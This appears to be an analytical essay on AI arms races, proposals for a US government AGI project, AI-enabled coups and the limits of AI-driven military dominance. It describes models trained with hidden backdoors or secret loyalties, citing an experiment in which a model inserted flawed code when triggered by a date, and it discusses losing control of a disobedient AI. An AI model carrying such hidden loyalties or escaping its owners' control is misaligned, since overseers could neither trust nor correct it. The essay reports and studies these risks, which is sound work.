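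The cyberattack model concerns software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side finds one at random per unit of effort. If the attacker spends *A* units and the defender *D*, with neither above ten, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is *A*(10 − *D*)/10. With two units each, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. With five each it has 2.5, with eight it has 1.6 again, and with ten it has none, because the defender has found every flaw.

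A two-to-one lead can be very valuable at one level of technology and worthless at another. If the attacker puts in twice the defender's effort, it has 3.2 usable flaws when the defender puts in two units and five when the defender puts in five. When the defender puts in ten, the attacker still has none, however much effort it makes.

The model covers a single round, but it suggests why a state with a temporary lead in AI might want to act early. If its tools find all ten flaws while its rival still relies on people who find two, the state has eight it can exploit. If it waits until the rival has equally good tools, it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders would benefit only if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner. Defenders must also install the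 repairs, which can take power stations and hospitals years.

Ground invasions show the same pattern for essentially the same reason. An attacker exploits gaps until the defender can close them. When armies are small, an attacker can mass its troops at a weak point in the defender's line, but once armies are large enough to fill the whole front, no weak points remain and the defender benefits from fighting behind cover. The Allies succeeded in Normandy in 1944 partly because deception made Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended all of them.

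Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence against drone swarms might follow this pattern but missile defence probably would not, so one can't assume that ever more AI will eventually make every kind of attack harder. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. It finds that states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must then spend heavily to deter each other and the wars they do fight are large. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller.

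### Nuclear weapons and domestic politics

A decisive lead over a nuclear power must be far larger than these models imply. In the race model the losing team receives a payoff of 1 − *e*, whereas a real loser might still be able to destroy the winner's cities. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear missiles and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. On average three get through, and the chance that none does is about 5 percent. To have even a fifty-fifty chance of escaping unharmed, the leader would need a nearly 99.8 percent chance of stopping each missile. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one undiscovered mistake could affect hundreds of missiles.

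The models also treat each competitor as a single actor with fixed preferences. A reader of Armstrong's post *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator, which could make teams take precautions, but only in its own country. If a government took over its country's laboratories, there would be fewer teams, which usually lowers the risk, but officials who think about conquest might feel more enmity towards foreign rivals than company managers did. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, and everyone knew everyone's capability, the risk of disaster in the model would fall only from 45 to 42 percent.

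## Arguments for and against a government project, 2024–2025

Until 2024, the idea that a government might take over its country's AI laboratories came up mostly in academic models and online discussions. Then, within ten months, a former OpenAI researcher predicted it in a widely read series of essays, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a national programme, and two consultants published a study of how to run one. The essays and the study were mainly about superhuman AI. But a government would have to start its project before such AI existed, so for a year or more the project might have early general AI, which people could still direct.

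### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April over what it considered a leak, and he launched an investment fund for general AI alongside the essays. He therefore had a financial interest in persuading people that general AI was near.

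The argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from the military value of a technological lead. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" used the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. By its figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The chapter attributed the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superhuman AI compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a state two or three years ahead would have a lead of that size. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a lead of months might decide a war.

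This conversion of years into decades assumes that armed forces receive new weapons about as fast as researchers design them. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training people to use them. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes also let those weapons do far more damage than they would have done to a skilled army. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thought superhuman AI could defeat even a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and intercepting whatever it launched. He pointed to Israel's defence against an Iranian attack in April 2024. The defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles, but that rate would not be good enough against nuclear missiles.

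*Situational Awareness* argues that China could compete with the United States, because it could build power stations and data centres faster and steal what it had not invented. This leads to its case, in *IV. The Project*, against leaving private firms in charge. It claims that no company could keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence service that had made them its top priority. Protecting them, it argues, would take vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres, much of which only a government could provide.

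Aschenbrenner also argued against leaving superhuman AI under a chief executive's command. The executive might be able to overthrow the government, and his employees could not stop him because AI would already have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner expected officials to find private command of such AI as unacceptable as a private nuclear arsenal. He also thought competing firms would race through the most dangerous stage, since any firm that delayed a training run for three months to check its safety would fall behind. A project that merged the firms could use part of its lead for such a delay.

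Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a prediction. He compared it with the American response to Covid, when the government went from complacency to shutting down the country within weeks. He expected alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027, some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and superhuman AI by 2030. Kannegieter (2024), in the legal publication Lawfare, objected that the early dates rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. As of October 2026, most of the period Aschenbrenner gave for the project was still ahead.

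He did not think the technology would be safe in anyone's hands. He wrote that it would be difficult for anyone to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power", but he hoped the American constitution would be enough. Like Drexler in the 1980s, he wanted a group of democracies to take the lead and use that lead to stop others from building dangerous weapons. Countries that gave up their own projects would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the democracies would not attack them with superhuman AI.

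His model for the alliance was the Quebec Agreement, the atomic pact Roosevelt and Churchill signed in 1943. It is an awkward precedent because three years later, once the United States had the bomb, Congress ended atomic sharing with Britain, its closest ally. China would therefore have good reason to doubt a promise that depended on American restraint.

### The Commission and the Gladstone report

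In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program". The programme's purpose would be "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability", according to the recommendation as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on China but does not have to follow the Commission's advice.

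The Commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, along with priority for their supplies under defence rules. Despite the project's name, it did not propose that the government take over any company. The recommendation is still important here because an official body was asking for a national race to general AI, which a government could still own and direct.

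*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by the consultancy Gladstone AI, was the fullest study of how such a project might work. It drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. Harris and Harris left open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them as contractors or do something else.

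"America's Superintelligence Project" (2025) concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. On this view, the United States had no lead to protect until it secured the laboratories, and American advances might strengthen China before they strengthened the American government. The report's evidence is hard to check because most of its sources are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out. The public cases it cites, such as the Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, show that spies and thieves have sometimes succeeded, but not that every laboratory has been compromised.

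If the Harrises are right, seizing a laboratory would give a state much less than it expected. The state would first have to remove the spies and replace vulnerable equipment, some of it made in China, which could take years. Everyone the Harrises asked agreed that a data centre of the necessary size would use too much energy to conceal. Knowing about the project, China could meanwhile speed up its own work and quietly delay deliveries of the generators and transformers that American data centres need.

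The Harrises wanted the project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. Whenever it developed a capability that could buy time, they wanted the government to quickly use it in offensive operations. In effect, they proposed that the United States use AI against its rivals before superhuman AI existed. They aimed to stop China from building superhuman AI first, which is a much narrower goal than ruling other countries. But China would find it hard to tell a campaign with that limited goal from the start of a larger one.

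Some believed China was already in the race to build superhuman AI, partly because it had announced an investment worth about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices. The investment was a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to finance the whole AI industry, so it is weak evidence of a national drive for superhuman AI.

### Control without a takeover

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made a different prediction in 2024, which they called soft nationalization. They expected the government to tighten its control of AI companies step by step as its security worries grew, and to take ownership only as a last resort. It already had many milder options. It could place permanent officials inside a laboratory, require security clearances, require advance approval for large training runs, classify research, or demand a seat on the board. It could also acquire a "golden share", which lets its owner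 veto major decisions.

They thought full nationalisation unlikely for practical reasons. Several AI developers belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of the business. A takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and officials would fear slowing the research they wanted. The government has taken large stakes in companies before, such as General Motors in 2009, but General Motors was a failing firm in need of rescue, and its owners had little power to object.

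Cheng and Katzke's theory is hard to prove wrong because it covers so much. The measures it lists range from reporting rules that many ordinary industries already face to majority ownership, and one early reader pointed out that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly amount to nationalisation. The theory also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's prediction less than it seems to. He did not expect the army to employ AI researchers, and thought the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The two predictions differ on whether the leading laboratories will merge. Aschenbrenner expected them to agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'", while Cheng and Katzke expected them to remain separate companies under growing pressure.

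A government could use AI against a rival under either arrangement. Gradual control makes this easier in that the legislature may never vote on a single decision large enough to provoke a debate. But it also makes it harder, since a company that keeps its own managers, lawyers and staff can still refuse a request or sue the government.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* raises another objection to Aschenbrenner's analogy. A secret project makes sense if the technology depends on a hard step that the government can keep a rival from reproducing, and most military technologies have no such step. Scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and carry out long tasks, is a poor candidate because a few engineers at a start-up can build a good version in months. Chips and very large data centres are much harder to reproduce, but if they are the obstacle, the United States can restrict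 exports of chips and chipmaking machines without merging its laboratories. A merger would help mainly if the decisive step were a secret method that a few hundred people could keep to themselves.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a deeper objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind the race: that superhuman AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a state with these beliefs still should not race, because it would have to get past three dangers to win.

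The earliest danger is war. If superhuman AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence and may attack it before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but Katzke and Futerman consider this unrealistic, as do the Harrises. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

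Fear of American retaliation might also deter a rival from attacking. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival could choose a limited attack, perhaps through computer networks, and hope to keep the war small. This shows that war is possible, but not how likely it is. Their argument also depends on each state expecting the worst of the winner. A winner that cared only about survival might stop once it was safe, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to attack. But no government could be sure of another's intentions, and American advocates of the race had made matters worse by writing openly about military superiority.

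The next argument concerns loss of control. An AI that could defeat the world's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its owner if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene, and fast progress leaves little time to develop ways to control the AI. The first point follows from the assumption that the AI could defeat any military. The second is less certain, because a large country that kept its research secret might pull ahead gradually.

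The last danger is that whoever controls the AI would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, and might use it to end American democracy. This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who wanted to win the race for the sake of democracy. It fits less well with the assumption that states care most about survival, because a country can survive a coup. The leaders who chose to race might also expect to hold that advantage themselves.

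Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even poor inspections could give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

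Another of their examples leads to a very different conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superhuman AI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. They accept that the United States would go ahead, even though it is 80 percent confident that China would not. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one.

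In this second example, a state should stop only if its rival is less likely to go ahead than its own project is to end in disaster. If war and domestic tyranny raised the risk of racing from 10 to 50 percent, the United States could stop with only 50 percent confidence that China would stop too. Whether a race defeats itself therefore depends on how large the three dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They are right that even a small danger would make both states prefer a perfectly reliable agreement, but it would not be enough to make them accept an unreliable one.

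Inspections might be fairly reliable, because large data centres are easy to see. But inspectors would have to distinguish a project to build superhuman AI from ordinary commercial work, which uses the same chips and similar buildings. Some of the companies doing that work openly say they are trying to build superhuman AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better training methods could also reduce the size of data centre required.

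This argument applies much less to early general AI, which a state might spread through its economy without gaining a sudden military advantage. Such a state would not threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have less reason to attack. Two governments could therefore agree to ban superhuman AI and still compete to use early general AI for spying, cyberattacks and economic pressure.

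### Losing the people who can refuse

Aschenbrenner answered the worry about domestic tyranny by pointing to the institutions that already restrain the American government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders had lasted for centuries, he wrote, whereas AI companies' governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. But elsewhere in the essays he predicted that a dictator's robot soldiers and police would obey perfectly and end coups and rebellions. An American president's robots could be just as obedient, which would remove one of the checks he relied on.

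*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, two senior Justice Department officials left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. If AI could do the work of such people, whoever controlled it would no longer need their cooperation.

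The most direct route to a coup would be AI that openly obeys one person. A president might insist that military systems follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided how the systems should respond to an illegal order. The systems would not have to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene, and compromised AI systems might keep it from doing so.

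The head of an AI project could also order its AI researchers to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually these systems might design or run the army's weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide what they will do. In a 2024 experiment led by Anthropic, a model wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Loyalty to a person would be far more complex, because a system would have to act on it in situations nobody had prepared it for. Davidson and colleagues thought that in 2025 it would still be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a leading model unnoticed.

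A few people could also keep the best systems for themselves. Nobody has yet observed AI taking over AI research, but Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after it does, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years. If that happened, anyone with access four months before everyone else would have an enormous advantage in planning, persuasion and hacking.

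A single national project would increase these dangers because no outside organisation would have systems good enough to inspect its work, the armed forces would depend on one supplier, and a handful of officials could restrict access on security grounds. The Harrises share some of this concern, warning that a political appointee in charge of the project for four years might end up with more power than any leader in history.

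### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plan a coup or insert secret loyalties. They recommend that independent teams inspect the models, training data and code, that security measures apply to senior executives too, and that developers share their capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, to make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power, and to avoid a centralised project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

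Harris and Harris start from the nuclear chain of command, in which several people must act before anyone can fire a weapon. They suggest that major decisions should need several independent approvals, and that the overseers should talk directly to researchers, who would have legal protection if they reported problems. They want these checks ready for the transition period, before the AI becomes superhuman. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, because a launch officer has very few choices, while someone with a general AI can ask it for almost anything, including help in avoiding oversight.

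A leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and colleagues admit that this is a real risk, but they answer that one person could not remove all the safeguards alone, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. Their answer is most convincing where power is still divided, because the safeguards offer little protection after a government has merged the laboratories, chosen the inspectors and classified the results.

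Teaching AI to refuse orders also creates problems. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI that obeys neither is making political decisions. The person giving the orders can also lie to it about what is happening. Armed forces will be reluctant to buy weapons that might disobey in a war. An AI that acts on its own judgement is harder to control, so protecting against a coup this way can increase the risk that people lose control of the AI. Sharing the best systems with more organisations also gives spies more targets.

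Early general AI would probably be too weak for the most extreme versions of this danger. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass the best human experts, and some of their scenarios also need robots that can replace soldiers. A government with early general AI would still depend on many people, but it could quite soon automate surveillance, personnel vetting and much of the civil service, which would make the remaining people easier to watch and replace.

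### From weaker checks to aggression abroad

The people who can stop a coup can also obstruct a foreign attack. In 1950, NSC 68 counted public repugnance among the reasons against a preventive war, and it had to assume that such a war would need millions of willing soldiers and workers. A president whose AI could plan and carry out a cyber campaign would need only a small staff. Fewer people could leak the plan or resign over it, and voters would have no casualties to mourn.

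Some evidence suggests that such restraints affect what states do. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that dictators who answered to a civilian elite were about as peaceful as democracies, while those whom no domestic group could hold to account started more military conflicts. The comparison cannot show how a democracy would behave as its checks weakened, because the countries also differed in other ways. Secure rulers also have less need of a foreign war to win support at home, and weaker domestic checks do not protect a ruler from nuclear retaliation.

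Davidson and colleagues suggest that whoever led a coup in the leading AI country might go on to dominate the rest of the world by blocking other countries' AI projects, building new kinds of weapons or growing their economy faster than everyone else. Fear of foreign enemies could also make such a coup more likely, because a government that feels threatened will deploy military AI sooner and examine it less carefully.

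A rival must plan for the possibility that American checks will fail, even if they work well today. The Harrises recommend that the United States publicly commit to democratic oversight of its project, partly to win other countries' support. But they also want information about major decisions to stay within a small group, so a foreign government would have little way to confirm that the oversight was real.

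## What early general AI could do for a state that held it, 2025–2026

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building general AI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The government would have to use it for particular tasks, and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. A country without ships, for example, would gain little from an AI that could plan a perfect naval blockade.

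Nuclear powers would be the hardest to dominate. James Fearon makes the fullest sceptical case in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, or 7 percent of America's. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it give them up despite having thousands more nuclear weapons itself.

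Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. He thinks general AI would mostly add to a state's military strength. For that strength to decide a conflict with a nuclear rival, the state would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, or intercept nearly all of them. He doubts that even superhuman AI could reliably do either, and early general AI would be less capable.

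### Cyber attack

A state with early general AI could try cyberattacks first, because they need little new hardware. Thousands of copies of the AI could search a rival's software for flaws, write programs to exploit them, and move through the rival's networks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and had averaged 22 steps. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A later version of the model did better in May.

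On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Its 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's own classification does not show how an attack on a particular country would go. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, but a state that took over the model could ignore that limit.

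The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Even a system that can break into well-run companies is a long way from being able to disable a country, which has many thousands of networks with different equipment. Some have no internet connection, and staff can run others by hand. An attacker would need to break into many of these networks unnoticed, disrupt them all at once, and keep them out of action while defenders tried to repair them.

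Nuclear command systems are harder targets because they are already partly isolated from other networks. Fearon expects governments to isolate them further as the threat grows. For the radio links that must remain, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. He adds that an attack on communications would disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

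Keeping computers off the internet does not always protect them. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on portable drives. But its makers spent years preparing it, and it delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. A state that disabled a rival's nuclear forces for a week but failed to disarm it in that time would then face a frightened enemy with working weapons.

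An attacker might corrupt the information that leaders use to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, rather than disable the weapons themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) interviewed 32 experts on this problem and raised the concern that human control of launch decisions may not be enough if AI makes the information behind them unreliable. This is a serious danger, but it does little for a state that wants to dominate others, since misinformed leaders may launch as easily as hold back.

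Cyber weapons could also make governments more or less cautious. Fearon points out that commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, which might discourage both sides from starting a war. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state that doesn't know its forces are compromised may enter a confrontation expecting to win, and so may the opponent who compromised them. If one side could clear its own systems of intruders while disabling the other's, it might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly. Against a nuclear power, this would be the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described.

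### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state that wants to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons has to find them first. Countries rely on submarines and truck-mounted missiles because they move, which makes them harder to find than missiles in fixed silos. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, and AI could search those images far faster than human analysts can. *AI and ISR*, a forum post, suggests that a constellation of such satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where mobile missiles are likely to be.

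Submarines are harder to find because seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search for them mainly by sound. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed to such physical limits in a March 2026 80,000 Hours interview and concluded that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. AI can pick out a faint signal that a human operator would miss, but only if a sensor has recorded it. The state would therefore have to build and place many more sensors, which takes ships, factories and time, and its rival might notice.

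It would then have to combine all the readings into one reliable picture, a task called sensor fusion. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that this task may be too complex for any computer, even a quantum one, and that a defender can make it arbitrarily hard by adding decoys. Such proofs usually concern the hardest possible cases, and software often finds good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in theory. But an approximate answer is less useful here, because one missed submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

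Defenders could also move their weapons somewhere safer. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. An enemy's ships and aircraft could not easily hunt them there, although a lake is much smaller than an ocean and so quicker to search. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it could launch from a submarine or perhaps hide on the seabed, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

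### Missile defence

AI might improve missile defence by tracking incoming warheads and guiding interceptors more accurately. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggested that robot factories might also produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Early general AI could help design such factories, but someone would still have to build them.

An attacker has several ways to beat a defence of this kind. It can have its missiles change course at random, which makes them hard to intercept because no computer, however intelligent, can predict a random choice it has no information about. It can also use decoys. If it fears interference with its missiles in flight, it can program them before launch and leave out the radio link, though it could not then call them back.

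Fearon suggests that a government facing a near-perfect missile shield might also smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before it attacked Russian airfields in 2025. He appears to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

The joke makes a serious point, which is that if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, no defence can be adequate and there is little left to discuss. But Fearon's own remedy, hiding nuclear weapons in foreign cities, is alarming. A government that did this would have to trust the people guarding the weapons, and the discovery of a single one might start the war they were meant to prevent. Deterrence might survive in this form but be much more dangerous than it is today.

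### Whether a second-strike force would survive

Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could undermine the nuclear balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. His *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a state that uses AI-assisted research to find submarines and mobile missiles, guide its own missiles more precisely, and intercept any enemy missiles that survive its strike. More precise missiles could destroy their targets with fewer deaths, which might make a strike easier for politicians to accept. With missile defence, the strike would not have to destroy every weapon.

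Suppose a rival has *N* missiles, a surprise attack destroys a fraction *f* of them, and missile defence stops a fraction *d* of the rest. On average, *N*(1 − *f*)(1 − *d*) get through. If the rival has 300 missiles and the attack and the defence are each 90 percent effective, an average of three get through. To reduce that to one missile in every ten such wars, each would have to be about 98 percent effective. Either system alone would have to be nearly perfect to achieve the same results, so Pimpale is right that the technologies are more dangerous in combination.

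The attacker also has to know that the systems will work. If an attack depends on 1,000 separate steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every step succeeds is 37 percent. If each step were 99.99 percent reliable, that chance would rise to about 90 percent, but engineers would need around 30,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that one step was that reliable. A good plan would have backups for many steps, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack against real enemy forces, and a simulation would rest on the same assumptions as the plan. Fearon therefore thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

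His confidence in countermeasures depends on their arriving in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nuclear forces change slowly. Builders formally began the first American Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up research, a rival might find a way to track these submarines before the navy can modify or replace them.

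But an attacker also has to build sensors, interceptors and missiles, which cost more than the defender's quickest countermeasures. Within days or weeks, the defender can send more submarines to sea, disperse its trucks, keep bombers in the air and put out decoys. The greatest danger would be a method of attack that needed only new software, such as a better way of analysing recordings from existing sensors. The defender might not know the method existed, and so might not react.

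The answer also depends on the target. Russia has a large and varied nuclear arsenal, and its second-strike force would very probably survive the transition period. China's arsenal is smaller but growing quickly. North Korea has few nuclear weapons and little money for countermeasures, so a state with early general AI might come to believe it could disarm North Korea. Even without nuclear weapons, North Korea could bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

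### Autonomous forces

Fearon's main argument doesn't apply directly to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. A state that couldn't safely attack Russia or China might still use AI to overpower its neighbours, particularly those without a nuclear-armed ally. Swarms of armed drones could find and hit targets faster than human crews, without risking the attacker's soldiers. Amadori and colleagues also list "fog-of-war machines", which would make an enemy's information about the battlefield unreliable.

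New technology can matter a great deal in war. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. He expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better surveillance makes that more dangerous. But this holds only once both sides have AI. In his example, China begins an attack on Taiwan by disabling American forces in the Western Pacific, where bases are already vulnerable to missiles. Better targeting could make this opening attack more effective if China had it first.

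Turning a good weapon design into a military force takes factories, trained crews, spare parts and thousands of decisions by people who often disagree. AI could help with many of these decisions, but an air force may still resist giving up its pilots, and a legislature may push to build the factory in a poor location. A country that already makes drones by the million would gain sooner from early general AI than one with a better AI and no production lines.

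*Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons might also attack nuclear weapons and command centres too quickly for the victim to respond. Getting thousands of drones close to missile bases deep inside a large country would be difficult, although Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields suggests it is possible on a small scale. Such an attack would do little to submarines at sea.

### Faster weapons research

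AI could speed up the invention of weapons of every kind. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the respondents were experts on AI and had no special knowledge of how long it takes to test a missile or build a shipyard.

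Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, three for research and design and seven for testing, production and training. If AI makes the research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes 7.3 years. If AI also halves the remaining time, it takes 3.8 years. A state with a lead of less than a year would gain little from this unless the weapon was mostly software or the state already had suitable factories. Molecular manufacturing would remove much of the delay in production, but nobody has demonstrated it.

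Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may come from a country learning to run its arms industry far more efficiently than anyone else. This would require political and organisational changes that depend more on the quality of the country's government than on its AI. New biological weapons that AI might design would help even less with domination. They would add to a state's power to kill, which nuclear states already have in excess, and would not prevent retaliation.

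### Economic growth

A state might also become dominant by growing much richer than everyone else. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight possible futures. The one that comes closest to American dominance is "The New '90s", in which American companies build general AI in close partnership with the government, and everyone else is more than a year behind in building it and years behind in using it. The technology speeds up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, and the resulting growth strengthens the armed forces.

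The scenario depends on many conditions. AI must be better at finding weaknesses in computer security than at fixing them, which persuades the US government to control it directly. Export controls and security against theft must hold, the AI must do what its owners want, and the United States must avoid serious social disruption. In the report's other scenarios, China gains the most, several countries share the technology, an international treaty slows it down, or it spreads so widely that all governments lose power. Pavel and colleagues revised the scenarios after 26 interviews, and chose them for their importance rather than their likelihood. The 1990s are a modest example of dominance. Russia's economy had collapsed and the United States had no equal, but the United States did not disarm Russia.

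*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), also for RAND, models whether a lead of 3 to 24 months would grow or fade. In its simplest form, the model tracks two gaps between a leading economy and a follower, one in the quality of their AI and one in how widely they use it. Each gap would shrink on its own, but wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. A small lead keeps growing whenever βρ is larger than *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the annual rates at which the two gaps would shrink on their own, β is the effect of use on quality, and ρ is the effect of quality on use.

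In one of his examples, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the two effects, β and ρ, are both 0.9. The product of the effects, 0.81, is much larger than the product of the rates, 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its AI does not improve itself. In another example, the gaps shrink at 0.25 a year and the effects are only 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the effects is 0.005, well below the product of the rates, 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

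Sytsma ran the full model, which also includes hardware and capital, thousands of times with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on how long the initial lead was and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

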